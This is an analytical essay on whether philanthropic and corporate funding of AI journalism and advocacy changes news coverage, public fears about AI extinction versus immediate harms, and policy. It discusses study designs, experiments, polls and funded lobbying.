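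All these studies sort articles by subject, and some also sort them by country, politics or the writer's employer, but none records whether a donor paid for the reporting. Except for the collection of documents about AI and art, which runs into 2025, their data end by October 2024, before Tarbell's larger classes, Humanity AI and the OpenAI grant to Axios. The studies are therefore more useful as a baseline than as a test of whether donor money changes coverage. Those that cover several countries also failed to download most of the articles they sought, often because of paywalls, so a subscription outlet such as Bloomberg would be poorly represented.

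Even with a complete archive, the effect of donor money might be too small to detect. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos had links to about 163,000 articles from 34 months, or about 58,000 a year, before they lost some to paywalls. If each of Tarbell's 16 fellows in 2025 had written 50 articles, they would have produced 800, or about 1.4 percent of a year's total. An effect that small would not be noticeable in the worldwide figures, though it could be large in the newsrooms where the fellows worked.

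### Why timing misleads

Tarbell began in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Its budget and the volume of AI news have both grown enormously since, but this is weak evidence that its funding increased coverage, because almost anything else that grew along with the AI industry would show the same correlation.

If a newsroom hosted a donor-funded reporter from September 2023 to May 2024 and its coverage of AI risk doubled, the increase alone would not show that the funding caused it. During those nine months, President Biden signed his executive order on AI, OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated Sam Altman, and the European Parliament passed the EU's AI law. AI executives had also signed a public warning about extinction a few months earlier. Any competent editor would have run more stories about AI risk in that period, with or without a donor. Similarly, OpenAI's disclosure in 2026 that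 AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face was news whether or not a foundation paid the reporter covering it.

Public interest in AI followed the same pattern. Hernandes and Corsi compared the share of American and Brazilian news that mentioned AI with how often people searched Google for it. All the correlations were between about 0.91 and 0.94, including those between one country's news and the other's searches. A few American fellowships could hardly explain why American coverage of AI rose and fell with Brazilian searches. A common cause, such as the release of new AI products, is much more likely.

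News coverage can also influence what donors fund. Foundation staff who read about AI every day may decide to pay for AI reporting, and an editor with too few reporters to cover AI has a good reason to apply. Grants would then arrive just as coverage was about to grow anyway.

Donors sometimes create the news as well. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which later gave money to Tarbell, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of large AI models. According to Bruinsma and colleagues, much media attention then turned to long-term risks. If the letter caused some of that shift, a donor influenced coverage without paying a newsroom. Researchers who looked only at grants would miss this influence, and those who looked only at timing might attribute the letter's effects to a newsroom program.

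### A study that could measure the effect

A better study would compare coverage at newsrooms that host funded reporters with coverage at similar newsrooms that don't, before, during and after the placement. News events would affect both groups, so any extra change at the host newsrooms could be due to the placement. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

All the numbers in the following example are invented. Researchers collect the AI stories of several hosts and several comparison newsrooms over three periods of nine months. People who can't see the byline, the outlet or any funding note decide whether each story is mainly about catastrophic risk. The averages per newsroom are:

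| Invented figures | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts: AI stories | 200 | 300 | 260 |
| Hosts: share about catastrophe | 10% | 18% | 15% |
| Comparison newsrooms: AI stories | 200 | 250 | 250 |
| Comparison newsrooms: share about catastrophe | 8% | 12% | 12% |

The share of stories about catastrophe rises by 8 percentage points at the host newsrooms during the placement and by 4 points at the other newsrooms, so the estimated effect of the placement is 4 points. After the reporter leaves, the share is 5 points above its starting level at the hosts and still 4 points above at the others, so the estimated effect shrinks to 1 point.

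The placement affected the number of AI stories as well as their subjects. Without it, a host would have been expected to publish 250 AI stories, 35 of them (14 percent) about catastrophe. It published 300, including 54 about catastrophe. About seven of the 19 additional catastrophe stories come from publishing more AI stories with the usual mix of subjects, and the other 12 come from the change in the mix. A critic of slanted coverage should care mainly about those 12, while a donor who simply wants more AI reporting might be pleased with the 50 extra AI stories.

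Researchers could then separate the funded reporter's stories from everyone else's. If the reporter wrote 50 stories, 20 of them about catastrophe, then the other 34 catastrophe stories made up 13.6 percent of the 250 stories colleagues wrote, almost exactly the expected 14 percent. In this case, the placement would have added a reporter with a particular interest without changing how the rest of the newsroom worked.

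One host and one comparison newsroom would not be enough, because the mix of stories varies by chance. With the numbers in the table, the estimate of 4 points would have a standard error (the typical error due to chance) of about 4 points, so chance alone could easily explain it. With 16 hosts and 16 comparison newsrooms, the standard error would fall to about 1 point at best. Tarbell had 16 fellows in 2025, so a study of that size is possible, although some fellows may have shared a host.

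Sorting errors would also hide part of an effect. If a language model found only 70 percent of the catastrophe stories and wrongly counted 5 percent of other stories as catastrophe stories, a real difference of 4 percentage points would appear as 2.6. The model in the 27-country study made enough mistakes for this to be a serious worry, so people should check a large sample of its classifications.

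### The problem of who becomes a host

The calculation assumes that without the placement, coverage at the hosts would have changed by as much as coverage elsewhere. But newsrooms decide whether to host a reporter, and Tarbell decides which candidates they meet. An editor who has just become worried about AI might ask for a fellow and also assign more risk stories to the existing staff. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the hosts' share would have risen by 7 points without any fellow. The placement then added only 1 point, and the study would overstate the donor's effect by 3 points that were due to the editor.

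The estimate can also be too low. A newsroom may want a fellow because its only AI reporter has quit. If its share of catastrophe stories would have risen by 2 points without the fellow, the placement added 6 points rather than the estimated 4.

Researchers can check for this problem by collecting stories from several years before the placement. The comparison is more believable if coverage at the host and comparison newsrooms followed similar trends until the placement began. If the hosts' coverage was already changing faster, the placement probably doesn't explain all of the later difference. Researchers can't detect an editor's sudden change of mind from old stories, so the best comparison group would be newsrooms that also wanted a fellow but didn't get one. Tarbell presumably knows which newsrooms those are and could give researchers the list.

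It would be better still if Tarbell chose at random when two equally suitable newsrooms want the same fellow and the fellow is happy with either. It could also randomly assign some newsrooms to start hosting a few months later than others. Newsrooms might dislike this, but King, Schneer and White persuaded 48 outlets to publish articles at randomly chosen times, which was a bigger imposition.

The same method would work for other donors if researchers changed what they counted. For Omidyar Network or the Pulitzer Center, they could count stories about labor and corporate power, and compare grantees' work with that of applicants who narrowly missed a grant. For OpenAI's grant to Axios, they could count critical stories about OpenAI before and after the grant, and use critical stories about Anthropic and Google to account for changes in the general mood toward AI companies. OpenAI now makes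 so much news that Axios has few reasons to write less about it, so the tone and choice of stories would matter more than the total number.

Newsrooms also copy each other. If a funded reporter breaks a story about a failed safety test, the comparison newsrooms will probably follow it up, which will raise their share of risk stories too. The calculation would then understate the placement's effect. Researchers could reduce this problem by tracing who published each story first, and by choosing some comparison newsrooms in places or languages where editors are less likely to follow up an American scoop.

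## Do AI narratives change public opinion and policy?

A newsroom can publish more stories about AI causing human extinction without changing what its readers fear or what legislators do. Yet people on both sides of the AI debate make confident claims about the effects of such stories. Critics of the industry say that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. The industry's defenders say that any negative coverage of AI turns people against a useful technology.

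### Distraction and doom

In September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of SpaceX all urged slower development of AI because it might endanger humanity. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called such talk a "highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". Lennard pointed out that the warnings came just as Americans of different politics were turning against data centers and AI in classrooms. On this view, the executives' sincerity hardly matters, because senators who spend time on extinction have less time for bias, surveillance, labor and corporate power.

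The argument that fears of an AI catastrophe distract from present risks dates back to at least 2023, when the journal Nature published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes the editorial. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers.

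Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers with no commercial stake are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but a warning can take up a senator's time whether or not it is sincere.

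President Trump has made the opposite complaint. In a September 14, 2026 post, he described a "SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). A milder version of the complaint, without alleging a conspiracy, is that stories about deepfakes, layoffs, suicidal teenagers and rogue agents, even if accurate, may together scare people away from a tool that could help them. Some people who want to reform AI have a related worry. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises advocates to move away from stories of "inevitable harms" and explain how better design could reduce bias.

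If stories about AI causing human extinction displace other worries, people who read them should worry less about bias and jobs. If the stories instead make readers more wary of AI in general, those worries should grow too.

### What happened when people read about extinction

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the main test of the displacement claim. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, for three experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

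Three groups of participants each read five headlines with the opening lines of the stories. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news stories in the style of The New York Times, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various kinds of harm, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how great its impact would be.

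The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. The p-value, adjusted for the many tests in the study, is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
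| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

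The headlines made people think AI somewhat more capable of catastrophe, but did not consistently make immediate harms seem less serious. Six of the seven results on immediate harm are increases, though only one of those is statistically significant. The exception is a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall is less than 5 percent of the scale's range, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. But it is the only result that looks like displacement, and people who cite the study rarely mention it.

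Participants also thought immediate harms were much more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read. They expected the two to have about equal impact.

The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in citing the study as proof that the displacement claim "simply is not true". Participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas the worry is about years of coverage. They also gave most of their ratings on separate scales, so they could give every harm a high score. Making them choose between harms would have been a harder test. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks, but they base their conclusion on the ratings. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present problems.

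The experiment also gave each person only one kind of story, while the public hears several at once. Gilardi and four colleagues have identified four competing narratives about generative AI: existential risk, immediate risks to society, a balance of risks, and "effective accelerationism" (cited in Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, *Method, Mind, and Morality*, 2026). Accelerationists want rapid development and think its benefits far outweigh its risks, which they consider minimal, according to University of Stuttgart's *New publication* (2024). A reader who sees an extinction story beside an accelerationist's rebuttal may end up with roughly the same views as before. Anthis and colleagues conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023, and warn that promoting a nuanced position is difficult because people fall back on familiar frames.

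There are few newer tests. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. People who attend a talk about AI and extinction are unusual, and without a comparison group it is hard to separate the effect of the speaker's arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 works on public attitudes to AI. Only 12.4 percent, or about 31, used survey experiments, and about eight analyzed news coverage.

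### Why senators differ from survey participants

A person can worry about extinction and bias at the same time, but hearing time spent on extinction can't also be spent on bias. Extinction stories could therefore displace other subjects in Congress, in foundations' budgets or in the news, even if the experiments' findings about readers are completely correct.

Displacement is difficult to judge from percentages because the total amount of AI coverage can grow. Suppose a newspaper goes from 100 AI stories a year to 300, and the share about extinction rises from 5 to 15 percent. Other AI stories fall from 95 to 85 percent, but their number rises from 95 to 255. If anything has lost space, it is probably a subject unrelated to AI. Coverage changed in a roughly similar way after ChatGPT in the Swedish opinion pages that Bruinsma and colleagues studied, and pieces on near-term risks increased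 faster than pieces on long-term ones.

Grants seem to have followed a similar course. Humanity AI promised its $500 million, mostly for work on present harms, more than two years after the extinction warnings of 2023. Some of its members may have given more because they disliked how much attention extinction was getting. Displacement would be clear if a foundation cut its grants for work on discrimination to fund work on catastrophe. The Packard Foundation has supported both Horizon and Humanity AI, which suggests that a donor can fund both kinds of work.

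The evidence on legislators is older and less direct. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared 4.9 million public tweets about AI with 1,477 by members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. When the public tweeted more about AI, members of Congress tended to do the same afterwards. This pattern also held for tweets about AI's economic side, but not for those about its ethical side. Yet 28 percent of the members' tweets raised ethical and social issues, compared with 5 percent of the public's. Much of the members' interest in these issues must have come from elsewhere, and experts and advocacy groups are likely sources.

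Those years came before the big extinction warnings, so Schiff's figures can serve as a baseline. Repeating the count for 2023 to 2026 and finding fewer messages about ethics, not just a smaller share, would provide the first solid support for the displacement claim. Any such change could spread beyond Washington. *Bottom up?*, an analysis of more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021, found that state legislators consistently respond to what members of Congress are discussing and to the public in their own states.

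An experiment in late 2021 shows that legislators notice a well-told story (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators, randomly assigning each one of six messages. Some messages told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. Others gave neutral expert information, and the control message only introduced the think tank. Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar.

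Stories raised this engagement by 30 percent over the control message, and did at least as well as expert information. Messages about ethics did as well as messages about the economy and competition with China, among both Democrats and Republicans. For donors, this means that a think tank can win some attention for almost any serious framing of AI. But clicks don't show how people will vote, and none of the messages was about extinction, so the experiment can't show whether one subject draws attention away from another.

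### What Americans fear most

Pew Research Center (2026) has the longest useful series of polls. Pew asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
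| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Public concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023 and has barely changed since. Most of the donor money for AI journalism came after the jump. Tarbell grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, and Humanity AI started in October 2025, yet Pew found the same level of concern in June 2026 as in 2023. This timing is evidence against the claim that donors caused most of the rise, though their funding could still have had an effect that something else canceled out.

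The exact share of Americans who view AI negatively depends heavily on the survey question. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, but that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

Polls on extinction show how much wording matters. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A month later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that only 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction. The gap is much smaller if we count only the 38 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents who were "very" concerned. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people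 more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting by themselves.

ABC's poll, which it ran with The Washington Post and Ipsos, asked about several dangers in the same way, so it allows a rough comparison with what donors pay for:

| Possible result of AI's growth | Americans who see a high risk | Who funds work on it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% | Coefficient Giving, partly through Tarbell |
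| Loss of many jobs | 65% | Humanity AI and Omidyar Network; Tarbell since 2026 |
| People unable to make decisions without AI | 62% | Seldom a named priority |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% | Humanity AI and Omidyar Network |
| Human extinction | 33% | Coefficient Giving, Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute |

The public's priorities are closer to those of the labor and accountability funders than to those of the donors who fear a catastrophe. People have worried about machines taking their jobs for two centuries, so this doesn't show that the labor funders persuaded anyone. The catastrophe donors may also have had some effect, since a third of adults see a high risk of extinction, a large share that might have been lower without the campaigning. Dependence on AI worries 62 percent of Americans, and it seems to have become a leading concern with little help from any of the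 funders. ABC's list leaves out bias and surveillance, so it can't be used to compare them with these other concerns.

People's knowledge of AI is harder to measure. In June 2025, 95 percent of American adults said they had heard at least a little about it, but that could include both people who had only read a headline and people with a degree in the subject. More of them now have some experience with AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49 percent used chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, though Pew had changed the question slightly.

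### Chatbots, layoffs, data centers and chief executives

Using AI may make people like it more. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an experiment on 1,041 working-age adults in Britain, some of whom used generative AI. Those who used it came to see it more favourably. They also became more supportive of progressive social policy, although they felt no more at risk. If this also happens outside experiments, wider use of chatbots may have hidden some of the effect of gloomy news in Pew's figures.

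ABC found that 42 percent of Americans thought AI was good for society, while 50 percent thought it was good for them personally. People know their own lives firsthand but learn about society largely from the news, so this gap is consistent with the complaint about negative coverage. But people can also reasonably find a chatbot useful and still think AI will put their neighbors out of work.

Pew Research Center reports that worry about job losses is rising and that young adults in particular have become more concerned about AI. Layoffs or news stories about them could explain this. To separate the two effects, a pollster could compare people in trades that have lost jobs with people who read the same news but work in trades that haven't.

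Data centers give people an even more direct reason to object. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building more of them, according to ABC, and opposition is higher still when the site would be in their own community. People who will have to live next to a data center can object to it without a foundation's prompting.

AI companies' own statements may be the strongest alternative to donor money as an explanation for recent alarm. In September 2026, a safety researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The heads of both companies warned the United Nations that humans could lose control of AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Large newsrooms would have covered these events without grants. When Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for slower development,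 he cited what "the CEOs have recently acknowledged" rather than a think tank.

Analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to be using their warnings to seek public favor and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Quinnipiac found that 74 percent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The second figure had hardly changed since March, so the September warnings did not make people more negative about everyday AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from the same month, describes a faster change.

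Party loyalty matters too. YouGov found that 53 percent of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. Voters may be following politicians they already trust. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research in which Swedes took their views on computers and robotics from their parties, rather than the parties taking theirs from voters. A Republican who hears Trump call the warnings a hoax has a reason to dismiss even an excellent article about them.

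### Which laws followed the advocacy

All the policies in this table had supporters with money behind them, and federal licensing and the state moratorium had funded opponents too:

| Policy | Funded support | Funded opposition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules in Biden's 2023 order | RAND staff, with Open Philanthropy grants | Not established | Signed, then revoked in January 2025 |
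| Federal licenses for advanced AI | RAND's Jeff Alstott | Cato Institute scholars | No law |
| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | R Street, which Google supports | Analysts at CSET, which Open Philanthropy launched | House passed it; Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| "Right to Compute" law | The American Legislative Exchange Council | Not established | Montana enacted it in April 2025 |

Neither side's donors reliably got the policies they wanted. Even the moratorium's defeat is hard to credit to CSET's donors, because the vote was 99 to 1, and senators of both parties who had never read a CSET paper must have had their own reasons. Funded advocacy seems to have mattered most on issues few people were following, such as the details of reporting rules or a model bill in one state.

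Public support hasn't been enough to make independent safety standards for AI a legal requirement either, so donors who change public opinion may still not change policy. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent wanted to require AI companies to meet such standards, even if that slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans would prefer to slow AI down but not stop it. Yet the day before Quinnipiac published its results, Trump said leading companies had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

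Advocates for AI ethics had similarly done better at setting the agenda than at changing policy. According to *Looking through a policy window*, they had remarkable success in getting American policymakers to talk about social and ethical issues. The government then added some of their concerns to a strategy that was still mainly about economic growth and competition with other countries.

### How to tell whether the money mattered

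A law passed after a grant might have passed anyway, so researchers need to compare legislators who received grant-funded help with similar legislators who did not. Public records can help narrow down who influenced a policy. The White House invited public comments before writing its 2025 AI Action Plan, and *The People Have Spoken*, by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, examines the roles of the technology industry and civil society in that process. A funded group probably had some influence if the plan includes an unusual proposal that appeared only in that group's comment, but researchers can't tell whose comment mattered when many groups proposed the same thing.

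Random assignment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could extend the email experiment by offering half of the 7,300 state legislators several briefings from a donor-funded think tank and following both halves for two years. If, to use invented numbers, 5 percent of those not offered briefings sponsored an AI bill and 6 percent of those offered them did, there would be about 183 sponsors in the first group and 219 in the second. The standard error of the difference would be about half a percentage point, so even a study of nearly every state legislator in the country could only just detect a difference of one point. Researchers would then have to check whether the new bills resembled what the donor wanted.

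Fellowships might show larger effects, because a fellow spends a year or more in one office. When two offices want the same fellow, Horizon or TechCongress could choose between them by lottery, as Tarbell could with newsrooms. Researchers could then compare the two offices' bills, hearing questions and votes, including those on bias and jobs. If offices with a Horizon fellow did more on catastrophe and less on discrimination than the offices that lost the lottery, that would be much better evidence than exists now for both the donors' influence and the displacement claim.
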